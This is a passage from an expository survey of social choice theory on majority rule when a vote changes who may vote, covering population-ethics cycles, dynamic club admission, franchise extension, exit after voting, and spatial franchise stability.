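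Comparing the number of approvals instead of the percentage reverses the bias. A plan that would create 10,000 voters, of whom 5,100 approve, beats a plan that would create 1,000 voters who all approve.

| Who judges the options | Can single-peaked preferences produce a cycle? | Can a hopeless option change the result between two others? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior electorate | No | No |
| Common electorate of each pair | Yes | No |
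| Union electorate of each pair | Yes | No |
| Majorities in both resulting electorates | Yes, with four or more options | No |
| Common electorate of the whole ballot | No | Yes |
| Union electorate of the whole ballot | No | Yes |
| Each option's own electorate, by approval share | No | No |

Only the prior electorate and approval shares avoid both faults, but each has a serious drawback. The prior electorate leaves out newcomers, and approval shares can override a unanimous preference.

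### Published impossibility theorems

We found no published theorem specifically about majority rule when the decision determines the electorate. The closest results either concern a fixed set of voters who are regrouped, or allow the population to change but use a principle other than majority rule.

Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, keeps the voters the same but lets somebody redraw their districts. Suppose four of nine voters support x and five support y. If two districts each contain two supporters of x and one of y, and a third contains three supporters of y, then x wins two districts out of three and therefore the legislature. Mori asks whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid this and imposes the following conditions:

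- Representative consistency: combining preferences within districts, and then combining the district results weighted by population, gives the same ranking however the districts are drawn.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Anonymity and neutrality: much as in May's theorem, the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike.

Mori proves that no rule meets all of these conditions when there are at least four options and the pool of possible voters is countably infinite. With two options, a rule does, but it declares a tie unless everyone has the same preference. The theorem doesn't cover annexation, since redrawing districts doesn't add or remove voters, but it shows how little of majority rule remains when the result must not depend on how voters are grouped.

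Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people exist, and its theorists have found cycles much closer to the garden's. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto 2024) begins with an example that Larry Temkin published in 1987. It has three possible people and three outcomes, each leaving out a different person, so any two outcomes have one person in common. The person in both the first and second outcomes is better off in the first, the person in both the second and third is better off in the second, and the person in both the third and first is better off in the third. If one outcome is better than another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, the three outcomes form a cycle. The three neighbours' cycle under the common-electorate rule has the same structure.

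Requiring almost unanimous support, instead of letting one person decide each comparison, does not prevent cycles. Sakamoto's condition, minimal almost weak Pareto, applies to some fixed number n of possible people. If n − 1 of them strictly prefer one outcome to another, and the remaining person does not prefer the second, perhaps because that person is missing from one of the two, then the first outcome is better. Sakamoto proves that no ranking can satisfy both this condition and acyclicity, the requirement that a chain of better outcomes never lead back to its start.

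His proof, for three people, uses six outcomes. The numbers show how well off each person is, and a dash means the person doesn't exist.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | – |
| C | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 2 | – | 4 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| F | – | 4 | 2 |

Each outcome in the table is better than the next one down for two people, and the third person doesn't exist in one of those two outcomes. So A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on to F. But F is also better than A, because it is better for persons 2 and 3, and person 1 doesn't exist in F. With 1,000 people, the same construction gives a cycle of 2,000 outcomes in which 999 people support each step and nobody opposes it. Requiring a large common electorate, or near-unanimity within it, would therefore not prevent cycles.

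Majority rule would fail in this table even with a fixed population. Everyone exists in A, C and E, and two people prefer A to C, two prefer C to E and two prefer E to A, which is Condorcet's original cycle. The changing population adds a cycle without opposition, which can't happen when the same people exist throughout. The garden examples better isolate the effect of changing electorates on majority rule, because their voters have single-peaked preferences and would produce no cycle if they all voted on every pair.

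Ties lead to a similar problem. Sakamoto's second theorem concerns a companion condition, under which two outcomes are equally good if n − 1 people are indifferent between them and the remaining person either is also indifferent or is missing from one of them. Suppose everyone starts equally well off. One person leaves and then returns slightly better off, while everyone else stays as they were. By the condition, each step produces an equally good outcome. Once this has happened for each person in turn, everyone is better off than at the start. If equal goodness is transitive, the final outcome is only as good as the first, which contradicts weak Pareto.

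A third theorem shows that if a ranking avoids cycles, treats people alike and doesn't compare one person's welfare with another's, then one person's absence from an outcome must sometimes be enough to block a preference shared by everyone else. Sakamoto regards this as a kind of veto, and it would leave many pairs of outcomes unranked.

The usual solution is to use more information than people's rankings provide. *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) shows that avoiding impossibility results takes stronger assumptions about measuring and comparing welfare when the population varies than when it is fixed. One approach gives non-existence a fixed welfare value, so that every person has a value in every outcome. Sakamoto objects that a low value lets a huge population of poor people outrank a smaller, happy one, while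 a high value lets one person living exactly at that value outrank a large population living well but slightly below it. Another approach lets each person set the value of their own non-existence, but nobody can ask future people what they would prefer.

That difficulty is much smaller when the options change only who may vote, as in the annexation case. The three neighbours could compare all three charters, and their preferences favoured b. The common-electorate rule produced a cycle because it left out most of these comparisons.

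## Repeated votes on membership by voters who look ahead

The voters so far have treated each vote as if it were the last. In the reservoir case, the townspeople who want the merger never consider what the villagers will do with their new votes. A voter who thinks ahead may reject a newcomer she likes, because that newcomer would get a vote on whom to admit next.

Suppose a reading club has three members, Alma, Bea and Carl, and will run for two years. Dov and Eve want to join. At the start of each year, the members vote on each candidate. A candidate gets in if at least half the members vote in favor. Newcomers can vote from the following year, and the club can't expel anyone. The table gives invented values for a year of each candidate's company.

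| Member | Value of a year with Dov | Value of a year with Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Alma | 2 | 3 |
| Bea | 2 | −6 |
| Carl | 2 | −6 |

Dov likes Eve too. If the members look only at the coming year, they admit Dov by 3–0 and reject Eve by 2–1. A year later Alma and Dov vote for Eve, and two votes out of four are enough to admit her. Bea then gets 4 from two years of Dov and −6 from one year of Eve, for a total of −2. Suppose instead that Bea and Carl vote against Dov in the first year and for him in the second. Dov then joins too late to vote for Eve, who is rejected because only Alma supports her. Bea's total is now 2, so a majority votes against Dov in the first year even though all three members like him.

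Dov could promise to oppose Eve. If the promise were binding, all three members would gain from admitting him at once, since each would have two years of his company instead of one. But once Dov has a vote, he has no reason to keep the promise.

Postponing Dov's admission works only because everyone knows which vote is last. Suppose the club has no closing date, and Bea gives next year a weight δ relative to this year, the year after a weight δ², and so on. Admitting Dov is worth 2 to her now and 2 − 6 = −4 in every later year, or 2 − 4δ/(1 − δ) in total. This is negative whenever δ is above one third, so unless Bea and Carl care very little about the future, they can keep rejecting Dov forever.

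### When one vote is enough to get in

*Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) studies this kind of reasoning under an even easier admission rule, where a single vote admits a candidate. The model has a fixed group of founders, a fixed list of candidates, and a society that lasts for k periods and then dissolves. At the start of each period, every current member may vote for any number of candidates. Nobody leaves, and everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

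Members care only about who is in the society with them and for how long. In the simplest version, each person regards every other person as a friend or an enemy. In each period, a member gets a payoff of 1 for each friend present and −(1 + ε) for each enemy present, where ε is a small positive number that breaks ties. Friendship need not be mutual, and a friend's friend may be an enemy.

With one period, a founder's best plan is to vote for her friends. Barberà and colleagues chose the rule partly for this reason, because any strategic voting that appears with several periods must then come from the fact that newcomers will vote later. The rule also lets any voter get a friend in without allies.

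Even so, members postpone admitting candidates they like. In one of their examples, a society lasts two periods and has two founders. Both like candidate a, but a likes candidate b, whom both founders dislike. If a founder admits a at once, a brings in b in the second period. The founder then gets 1 from a in each period and loses 1 + ε from b, for a total of 1 − ε. If both founders wait until the second period to admit a, each gets 1.

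A founder may also want to vote for an enemy. Suppose a single founder has five friends, the Bs. Each B has one friend of their own, a C. All five Cs like D, D likes E, and E likes nobody. Everyone else is an enemy, and the society lasts four periods. These are the founder's totals, leaving out ε:

| Founder's plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the Bs at once | 5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
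| Admit the Bs in period 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Admit the Bs and E at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 11 |

Under the first plan, the Bs bring in the Cs in period 2. This is safe because the Cs won't admit D until the last period, for fear that D would then bring in E. If the founder admits E at the start, the Cs no longer have that fear and would bring in D as soon as they could. The Bs dislike D, so they keep the Cs out until period 4. The founder therefore accepts one enemy for four periods in order to avoid five others for two periods.

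Much of this depends on ε. In both examples, the members who wait would be indifferent between waiting and acting if an enemy did them exactly as much harm as a friend did them good. If the Bs liked the Cs a little more than they disliked D, they would stop waiting. The examples prove that far-sighted members can have reasons to admit enemies and to delay admitting friends, but they don't show that such reasons are common.

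The general results support the same conclusion. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. With at least two founders, it is always an equilibrium for everybody to vote for every candidate, since no single member can then keep anyone out. In a one-period society with several founders, a set of newcomers can be an equilibrium result exactly when no founder would want to add anyone to it, because any founder could add people alone but none could cancel another's vote.

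For k periods, Barberà and colleagues work backwards. For every membership that could exist at the start of the last period, they pick a set of newcomers that meets this condition, or the member's own favourite if there is only one member. They then treat the results as the payoffs of the period before, and so on back to the founders. By varying the choices, they obtain every history of membership that voters can reach in a subgame-perfect equilibrium (one whose strategies remain an equilibrium from every point onwards, including points the voters never reach) without choosing at random. In the June 1998 version of the paper, Barberà and colleagues add that voters can reach any of these histories by looking only at who the members are now and how many periods remain.

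Ruling out strategies that would stop being an equilibrium later usually narrows down what can happen, but here it excludes no history of membership. Members can always support an agreement by threatening to admit everyone if somebody breaks it, and if all the others carry out the threat, no one gains by refusing to join in. Suppose two founders each have one friend, whom the other founder dislikes, and several candidates are enemies of both. The founders do best if both wait until the last period to admit their friends, and the threat of filling the society with enemies can make them wait. Barberà and colleagues doubt that members would believe such a threat, because carrying it out could destroy the society.

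A stricter requirement, due to Reinhard Selten, is that each strategy should still be a best reply if the other voters occasionally make mistakes. The threat fails this test, since in the last period a founder never loses, and sometimes gains, by voting only for her friend. Barberà and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium without random choices passes the test when there are two periods, each member's value for a group is the sum of her values for the people in it, and no two histories are worth exactly the same to anyone. They leave the case of more than two periods as an open problem.

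### Majority votes in a club with a seniority order

If one vote is enough to admit a newcomer, nobody can block one. Most clubs, parliaments and towns decide by majority, and *Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts 2015, first circulated in 1999) studies what happens under majority rule when voters look ahead. Roberts simplifies the problem by fixing the order in which people join. Potential members are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a club of size x consists of the first x. Each period, the members vote on the club's size in the next period, and they can shrink or enlarge it. Everyone lives forever and discounts the future by a factor δ.

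The crucial assumption is that the more junior someone is, the more they gain, or the less they lose, from a larger club. If u(x, i) is what person i gets in a period when the club has x members, then for any sizes x > x′ and any people i > j,

u(x, i) − u(x′, i) > u(x, j) − u(x′, j).

Roberts gives the eastward growth of the European Union as an example. If countries want to be near the centre of the Union, those further east gain more from eastward expansion, and they also join later.

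An equilibrium in this model is a rule that gives the club's next size for each present size. The size it prescribes must not lose a majority vote among the present members to any other size, given that everyone expects the club to follow the rule afterwards. Members therefore judge a proposal by the whole sequence of sizes that would follow from it. A majority may want to admit ten people and then no one else, but it can't bind the enlarged club, which may vote to change its size again.

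Roberts proves that the left-to-right order that makes majority voting work survives in equilibrium when voters look ahead. This needs proof because two proposals may lead to paths that cross, with one volatile and the other steady, and the most senior and most junior members could then combine against those in the middle. From any starting size, the club only grows, only shrinks or stays where it is, so it never cycles, and it settles after a finite number of votes. The outcome is the same as if the member of median seniority chose the next size each time. Such an equilibrium always exists, although it may require some random choices.

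To see why there are no cycles, suppose a club of nine shrank to five and then grew to seven. At size five, a majority must have preferred moving to seven over staying put. Junior members gain more from larger clubs, so everyone junior to that majority agrees with them, including members six to nine, who had just lost their places. A majority of the original nine would therefore have preferred going straight to seven, and the club would never have shrunk to five. A similar argument rules out a club that grows to a peak and then shrinks.

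This result does not apply to the reservoir case, which breaks the assumption about seniority. That assumption requires the villagers, who join last, to gain more from the merger than any townsperson, but they oppose it and most of the town wants it. Roberts's theorem therefore covers clubs whose newcomers favour further growth, but not those whose newcomers would rather not have joined. Roberts also assumes that everyone always wants to be a member.

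### Stable arrangements that most members would like to leave

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, do not assume the seniority order. Their theory covers any finite list of arrangements, such as club membership lists, constitutions or ruling coalitions. Each arrangement determines who belongs or rules and which coalitions are strong enough to change it. People in the model are patient, so they care mostly about the arrangement the group will end up with and little about the ones it passes through on the way.

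Suppose a club has five founders and three possible sizes. The small club contains only the founders, the medium club adds four people, and the large club adds eight more, for a total of 17. A majority of the current members can move to any size. Their rankings are as follows (again, the numbers are invented):

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three founders | Medium | Small | Large |
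| One founder | Small | Medium | Large |
| One founder | Large | Medium | Small |
| All twelve others | Large | Medium | Small |

The large club is stable because it is the first choice of 13 of its 17 members. In the medium club, five of the nine members prefer the large one, so the medium club would grow. The small club is also stable, even though four of its five founders would prefer the medium club. They know that the medium club would grow into the large one, and four of the five prefer the small club to the large one.

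The small club therefore fails the self-endorsement test, but it survives because the medium club isn't stable. Acemoglu and colleagues regard this as a general feature of collective decisions over time. They add that groups often resist changes that would make everyone better off, because those changes would lead to further ones.

A club's stability can therefore depend on the voting rules that would apply after it changed size. If the medium club required a two-thirds majority to change its size, the five members who want to grow would be one vote short of the six needed. The medium club would then be stable, so the founders would gladly move to it.

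An option can also change a club's decision even if the club never reaches it and no one in the club's majority wants it. Suppose the majority at each size wants to grow by exactly one step, but would rather stay put than grow by two or more. With four sizes, the fourth is stable and a club at the third moves to the fourth. The second is stable because moving to the third would lead to the fourth, so a club that starts at the first size moves to the second and stops. With five sizes, the fifth is stable, a club at the fourth moves to the fifth, the third is stable, and a club at the second moves to the third. A club that starts at the first size now stays there, because moving to the second would lead to the third.

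Working backwards requires a starting point, which the no-cycle assumption provides. It rules out any sequence of arrangements that returns to its start and in which, at each step, a coalition strong enough to make the change prefers the next arrangement. One can then list the arrangements so that whenever a coalition strong enough to change one arrangement prefers another, the preferred one comes earlier in the list. The first arrangement is stable. For each of the others, one checks whether a strong enough coalition prefers some stable arrangement earlier in the list. If so, the group moves, and if not, it stays. Under assumptions of this kind, Acemoglu and colleagues fully describe which stable arrangements a group can reach from each starting point, and they give conditions under which there is only one.

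The reservoir case violates the assumption with a two-step cycle, from separation to merger and back. Neither option can come first in the list, so the procedure can't start. Roberts proves that his clubs don't cycle when members look ahead, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues have to assume that the underlying preferences contain no cycles. Their theory therefore offers no prediction for groups in which each option creates an electorate that wants to switch to another option.

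### Why a median voter might give up power

Fear of later votes explains why members keep people out, but elites have often extended the franchise step by step. Jack and Lagunoff (2003) ask in *Dynamic Enfranchisement* when a voter who controls policy would choose to hand that control to someone else.

Jack and Lagunoff line up n citizens in some order, such as from richest to poorest. At first only those at one end can vote. In each period, the median voter decides the current policy (a tax rate, say) and who can vote in the next period. Under the model's conditions, enlarging the franchise amounts to choosing a new median voter further along the line, who can then set policy and extend the vote again. Jack and Lagunoff leave out the possibility of taking the vote away, so it can only spread.

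Every citizen also makes a private decision that affects other people, such as how hard to work, how much to give to a public project or whether to join a revolt. Jack and Lagunoff call all of these effort. Their main result, for equilibria that vary smoothly enough for calculus to apply, is that the median voter m extends the franchise if and only if, when the effects are added up over all other citizens j,

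Σⱼ (net value to m of a little more effort by j) × (change in j's effort as the next median moves along the line) > 0.

In other words, handing over power must change what other people do, and the change must benefit her on balance. If j's effort harms her, as it would in a revolt, then reducing that effort benefits her.

She can't get the same benefit by changing the policy herself. Suppose richer voters prefer lower taxes, and people work harder on a public good when higher taxes support it. A rich median voter would like everyone to work hard next year and could promise high taxes to encourage them. But next year she would take their effort as given and set her usual low rate. People know this, so they ignore the promise. If she gives the decision to a poorer voter, who wants higher taxes, they believe taxes will be high. Dov had no similar way to prove that he would vote against Eve.

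In one example of this case, Jack and Lagunoff give each citizen a fixed amount of land and let everyone benefit equally from the public good. They find an equilibrium in which each median voter passes power to someone whose landholding is a fixed fraction of hers. If the fraction were four fifths, control would pass from an owner of 100 acres to one of 80, then 64, then about 51, until everyone had the vote. Although the fraction stays the same, the number of new voters at each step depends on how many people own each amount of land, so the vote may spread in bursts.

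The process can also stop partway. In another version, citizens disagree about whether the public good is worth having, and its opponents work against it. A strong supporter may gain by passing power to a lukewarm one, because lower taxes reduce opponents' effort more than supporters'. Beyond a certain point this no longer holds, and some citizens never get the vote. In a third version, people's effort doesn't depend on who sets the tax, so the first median voter keeps power forever.

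The current median voter also knows that her successor may extend the vote further than she would like. She therefore chooses a successor closer to herself than she would if the extension were final. In the three-size club, the same worry stopped the founders from admitting anyone, but here the median voter can choose a smaller extension instead.

### Members who leave after the vote

*Voting for Voters* assumes that nobody resigns, and Barberà and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out strategies based on threatening to leave. If members can quit after hearing the result, a voter can end up worse off by voting for a candidate they like, even when there is only one ballot. Berga, Bergantiños, Massó and Neme (2003) studied this problem in *On Exiting after Voting*, and several papers on voting with exit followed.

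One departure can cause another. Suppose three members, Gil, Hana and Ivo, decide by majority whether to admit Jo. The table shows how much each of them values the others' company. Anyone whose total is negative leaves, and people outside the club get 0.

| Member | Gil | Hana | Ivo | Jo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gil | – | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hana | −2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Ivo | 2 | 2 | – | −5 |

Gil's total is 4, Hana's is 1 and Ivo's is 4, so everyone is content to stay. Gil and Hana both like Jo. If both vote for Jo, Jo gets in by 2–1, Ivo's total drops to −1 and he leaves. Hana, who mainly came for Ivo, then has −2 + 1 = −1 and leaves too. Only Gil and Jo remain, and Gil's total has fallen from 4 to 1.

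All three founders are worse off than if they had rejected Jo, so those who foresee the departures will vote against her, including the two who like her. This is an equilibrium, but so is a unanimous vote to admit her, since no member could change a 3–0 result alone. Theorists usually set the second equilibrium aside because voting yes is a dominated strategy here, meaning it never does better than voting no and sometimes does worse. The title of a 2007 paper by Berga and colleagues, *An undominated Nash equilibrium for voting by committees with exit*, refers to an equilibrium that avoids such strategies.

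Members' decisions about whether to leave can also have more than one equilibrium. If two members each stay only because the other does, then both staying and both leaving are equilibria. So the outcome of a vote may not determine the next electorate, because that can also depend on what members expect one another to do.

Stability also has a different meaning when people can leave. A society is then stable if nobody inside wants to leave and nobody who left would rather come back. The club of Gil and Jo is stable in this sense, since Hana would get −1 by returning and Ivo −3. The original club of three is also stable, so stability doesn't show which of the two clubs the founders should have chosen.

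Admitting a candidate only if every founder votes yes does make truthful voting safe in this setting, provided that a member's value for each person doesn't depend on who else is there. Suppose all the other founders vote truthfully. They then like every newcomer, so none of them has a new reason to leave. If a founder votes no on a candidate she likes, she can only lose his company, and if she votes yes on one she dislikes, she can only end up with him. So she gains nothing by misreporting her preferences, and everyone who was content to stay before the vote still is.

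The drawback is that any one founder can keep out a candidate whom all the others want. In the example, Ivo keeps Jo out under majority rule just by being ready to leave. He has only one vote out of three, but Gil and Hana value his company more than Jo's. A member whom nobody would miss has no such power, and the majority can admit whomever it likes.

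## Votes on membership when people disagree on several issues

Roberts's clubs and Jack and Lagunoff's franchise models are orderly partly because the people in them can be placed along a single line. Lageschulte and Nishimura study what happens when people disagree about more than one thing. In their model, each person's opinions are a point in an issue space, which can have one, two or more dimensions. A function f assigns each possible electorate A a policy f(A), also a point in that space. In a franchise election, the members of A vote on whether to replace A with another electorate, A′. A member at point x votes for the change if f(A′) is closer to x than f(A) is, votes against it if f(A′) is further away, and abstains if the distances are equal. Members don't value having a vote for its own sake, and they don't consider anything beyond the next policy.

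An electorate is franchise stable if no other electorate can win such a vote. It is disenfranchisement stable, a weaker condition, if no electorate made up of only some of its present members can win. A group that would never expel anyone may still want to admit outsiders, so it can be disenfranchisement stable without being franchise stable.

### A policy that no majority would leave

In spatial voting theory, an electorate's core is the set of policies that no majority of its members would exchange for any other point in the space. An electorate whose policy is in its core is franchise stable, because any rival electorate A′ would produce some point f(A′) in the space, and no majority of its members prefers that point to the present policy. The corollary to Black's theorem is the special case of a line, where the median member's favourite policy is in the core.

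The median result applies only when an electorate's present members vote on their own policy. The majority cycles among the garden charters arose because different people voted in each comparison, so they don't contradict the result, even though preferences there were also single-peaked.

On a plane, the core is nearly always empty. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains the condition Charles Plott found in 1967. If the number of voters is odd and no two share a favourite point, a policy is unbeaten only if it is one voter's favourite point and the other voters form pairs on directly opposite sides of it. Voters at (0, 0), (3, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −5) meet the condition, so (0, 0) is in the core. If the voter at (−1, 0) moves to (−1, 1), the core is empty.

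An electorate without a core may still be stable, because a franchise election restricts the alternatives. In ordinary spatial voting anyone can propose any point, but in a franchise election the only available policies are those that some electorate would produce. A population of 27 people has 134,217,727 possible electorates, while a plane has infinitely many points.

Requiring more than a simple majority also helps. Miller presents a theorem by Joseph Greenberg that a space with m dimensions always contains an unbeaten policy if a change needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. This is more than two thirds on a plane and more than three quarters in three dimensions. The stability proof still applies as long as the electorate adopts one of these unbeaten policies.

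### Twenty-seven voters whom no policy function can keep together

If three members' preferred policies lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 8 units, a group policy at the centre is about 4.6 units from each of them. Any two members can gain by expelling the third and adopting the policy halfway between their own preferences, which is only 4 units from each.

A different function might prevent this. If the group always adopted the favourite policy of its most senior member, these three would be stable. Expelling that member would give the next most senior their favourite policy, but the third would be 8 units from the policy either way and would abstain, so the vote would tie. Perhaps another function could make every electorate stable, as the median does on a line.

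Lageschulte and Nishimura prove that none can while meeting a weak condition called unanimity, which requires an electorate to adopt a policy if it is every member's favourite. A sole voter therefore gets their favourite policy.

The proof adds voters to the triangle. Seven stand at each corner, A, B and C, and one stands at the midpoint of each side. These three midpoints form a smaller triangle, with one more voter at the midpoint of each of its sides. The total is 21 + 3 + 3 = 27, and any two corners together have 14 votes, a majority.

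Whatever policy f picks for these 27 voters, those at two of the corners prefer the position of one of the six inner voters. Circles of radius 4 around the corners touch only at the midpoints of the sides, so any policy that isn't a midpoint is more than 4 units from at least two corners. The voters at those two corners prefer the midpoint of the side joining them, which is 4 units from each. If f picks a midpoint, such as that of AB, the policy is 4 units from B and about 6.9 from C. The voters at B and C both prefer the inner point halfway between that midpoint and the midpoint of BC, which is about 3.5 units from B and 5.3 from C.

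Somebody can therefore propose removing everyone except the inner voter who stands at the preferred point. By unanimity, that voter's favourite becomes the policy, and the proposal wins. These are the counts for three policies that f might choose:

| Present policy | Where the sole remaining voter stands | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the triangle | Midpoint of AB | 15 | 12 | 0 |
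| Corner A | Midpoint of BC | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Midpoint of AB | Halfway between the midpoints of AB and BC | 18 | 8 | 1 |

In the first row, the change takes the vote away from 14 of the 15 people who vote for it. The change is permanent because the one remaining voter has their ideal policy and has no reason to readmit anyone.

The general proof has the same form. It starts with n voters and a set of k points such that, for every possible policy, including the k points themselves, a majority prefers some point in the set. It then replaces each voter with k + 1 copies and adds one voter at each of the k points. A majority among the original voters now leads by at least k + 1 votes, so the k added voters can't reverse it. In the triangle example, n = 3 and k = 6.

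The same 27 people are unstable under every function that respects unanimity, which is a stronger result than showing that each function has some unstable electorate. But the theorem doesn't imply that every electorate on a plane is unstable, and Lageschulte and Nishimura leave open which of the electorates without a core are unstable.

Without unanimity, stability is easy to obtain. If the policy is the same whoever votes, nobody gains by changing the membership. A function could also assign every smaller electorate a policy that all the original members hate, which would deter expulsions. Lageschulte and Nishimura call this closer to a crude threat than to an expression of social choice. The only practical use they suggest is making students keep everyone in their group for a class project.

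### A new issue and the cost of neutrality

To study more ordinary groups, Lageschulte and Nishimura need a particular function, and they choose the centre of the yolk. A median line is any line across the plane with no more than half the voters on either side. If all the median lines cross at one point, which is rare, that point is in the core. Otherwise, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses all of them. Its centre is a rough equivalent of the median, and its radius measures how far the group is from having a core.

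Suppose a society disagrees only about left and right, and a scientist wants it to act on an issue nobody else has considered. In an invented example, four members are at −6, −3, 3 and 6 on the left–right axis and at zero on the new issue. The scientist is at (0, 8), neutral on the old issue and strongly in favour of action on the new one. The left–right axis is a median line, and so are the lines from the scientist to the members at −3 and 3. The yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle these lines form, and its centre is at about (0, 2.1). Without the scientist, the policy would be (0, 0). All four other members prefer that to (0, 2.1), so they expel the scientist by 4–1.

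The same happens whenever the scientist moves the policy straight up from the others' median. This takes the policy further from everyone on the axis, so none of them gains from keeping the scientist. A supermajority requirement wouldn't protect the scientist unless it gave the scientist a veto.

If the scientist moves to (3, 8), the view on the new issue is as strong as before but now comes with a right-wing position. The policy becomes (1, 2), and the vote on expulsion changes:

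| Member | Distance from the policy with the scientist | Distance without the scientist | Vote on expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 7.3 | 6.0 | For |
| −3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | For |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | Against |
| 6 | 5.4 | 6.0 | Against |
| Scientist | 6.3 | 8.5 | Against |

The right side now accepts some action on the new issue because the scientist also pulls policy to the right. Lageschulte and Nishimura find that if the two sides are uneven, the scientist can achieve more by joining the side whose pivotal voter (the member at −3 or 3 in this example) is further from the old median. That voter was less happy with the old policy, so they will accept more action on the new issue in exchange for a move in their direction.

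The alliance protects the scientist but not necessarily anyone else. In the example, a proposal to remove the members at −6 and 3 would move the policy to about (2.2, 2.6). The scientist and the member at 6 would gain. The member at 3 would also gain, because the new policy would be about 2.7 units away instead of 2.8. The proposal would pass 3–2, with the member at 3 voting for it despite being expelled.

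Lageschulte and Nishimura also construct an eight-member group in which one person would do better by giving up only their own vote. That person's presence changes which median lines determine the yolk and moves its centre away from that person's position. A vote to expel them would fail because too many of the others would be worse off, but they could choose not to vote. This is related to the no-show paradox, in which a voting method violates what *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) calls participation. No group actually votes by drawing a yolk, so Lageschulte and Nishimura take the example partly as a warning that the yolk's centre doesn't always show how well a group's decisions are likely to suit a given voter.

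### How much the policy can move

The yolk's size limits how far a franchise election can change policy. Miller shows that if the yolk has radius r, its centre can lose only to points within 2r of it. So when the present policy is at the centre, any winning proposal must lead to a policy within that distance. This does not limit changes to the membership, and a majority could still give all power to one person whose preferred policy is close to the centre.

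In large groups with evenly scattered opinions, the yolk is usually small. In Miller's simulations, its average radius in groups of several hundred voters is about a quarter of that in most small groups. Tovey (1990), in *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk*, proves that the radius shrinks to zero as the group grows if voters are drawn at random from a distribution with a true centre. A centre is true in this sense if any line that misses it has less than half the distribution on the side away from the centre. When opinions are clustered, the yolk can stay large. If a third of the voters are at each corner of a triangle, for example, it remains about as large as the triangle's inscribed circle however many voters there are.

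Polarisation into two camps has a similar effect. Miller gives an example with 435 voters, 218 on the left and 217 on the right, arranged much like the US House of Representatives. The yolk is large and lies against the inner edge of the majority's cluster, and if one voter changed sides, it would jump to the other cluster. Both sides in such a group would care a lot about who gets the next vote. This gives some support to Lageschulte and Nishimura's view that polarisation endangers the right to vote, although they offer no data on whether polarised countries restrict voting more often.

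### Cycles of any length

The two mirror-image groups, each of which votes to give the franchise to the other, form the shortest possible cycle. Lageschulte and Nishimura also build a cycle of three electorates in a two-dimensional plane. Each electorate has 13 members, seven of whom prefer the next electorate to their own.

The construction for longer cycles uses a third dimension. Any number of policies sit evenly around a horizontal circle, each 1 unit from the next. Each policy has an electorate of three people at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on it. Two of the three are directly above and below the next policy, √3 (about 1.73) units from it and √(3 + 1) = 2 units from their own. Because they are closer to the next policy, they outvote the third person and hand power to the next electorate. The last electorate hands it back to the first. A cycle of twelve electorates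 needs 36 people.

The construction works for any function that treats members alike and whose result rotates with their positions, because such a function must choose the centre when three members' positions form an equilateral triangle. In three dimensions, four electorates of three people can be arranged so that each would vote 2–1 to give power to any of the others.

### Short-sighted voters and simple distances

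These cycles depend on voters looking only one step ahead. In the two-group cycle, the members of A who vote to hand over power are 4 units from their own group's policy and about 3.46 from B's. If the groups merged, the policy would be halfway between the two, about 3.61 units from these members. Handing over power gives them the closest policy immediately, but policy then alternates between the two, at an average distance of about 3.73. They would prefer a lasting merger if they gave the next period's policy more than about 36 per cent of the weight of the current one. Lageschulte and Nishimura acknowledge that enough foresight can remove a cycle in this way, but they don't analyse far-sighted voters further.

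Another assumption is that people rank policies by straight-line distance. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022) cites an analysis by Henry and Mourifié suggesting that real voting data don't fit this pattern. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2025) describes experiments in which many real elections fit no arrangement of voters and candidates on a plane. These findings weaken the predictions about the scientist more than they weaken the impossibility theorem, whose general form doesn't depend on distances. For example, two of Condorcet's three voters, 2 and 3, prefer c to a, and c is voter 3's favourite, so if the group chooses a, they can vote to leave voter 3 in sole charge. A majority can do the same kind of thing if the group chooses b or c.

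The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, though readers can check its main examples with a little geometry. It doesn't show how often real groups are unstable. Testing one electorate means comparing it with every other, and Lageschulte and Nishimura know of no efficient way to do so. Hu and Bailey (2024) prove in *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* that, even for a single electorate, the usual shortcut for computing the yolk can put its centre far from the true one.

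The model also omits things that protect people's right to vote in practice. Many people would refuse to take away an opponent's vote even if they liked the resulting policy, and outside totalitarian states the law rarely excludes people directly for their opinions. Lageschulte and Nishimura expect exclusion to work through characteristics that correlate with opinions, such as living in the countryside, but many issues have no such characteristic that would be convenient to use. People can also change their opinions. The scientist at (0, 8) loses the vote because the other four never change their positions, but a scientist who persuaded even some of them that the new issue mattered might not need an ally on the right.

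## When who is affected depends on what is decided

Lageschulte and Nishimura ask whom the members of a group would admit or expel, and assume that the members have the right to decide this. Democratic theorists ask whether the members do have that right. If the villagers have a right to vote on their own annexation, the town has no authority to settle the matter alone, whatever its majority wants. Theorists call the question of who is entitled to take part in which democratic decisions the boundary problem, a name from a 1983 essay by Frederick Whelan.

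### Whelan's regress

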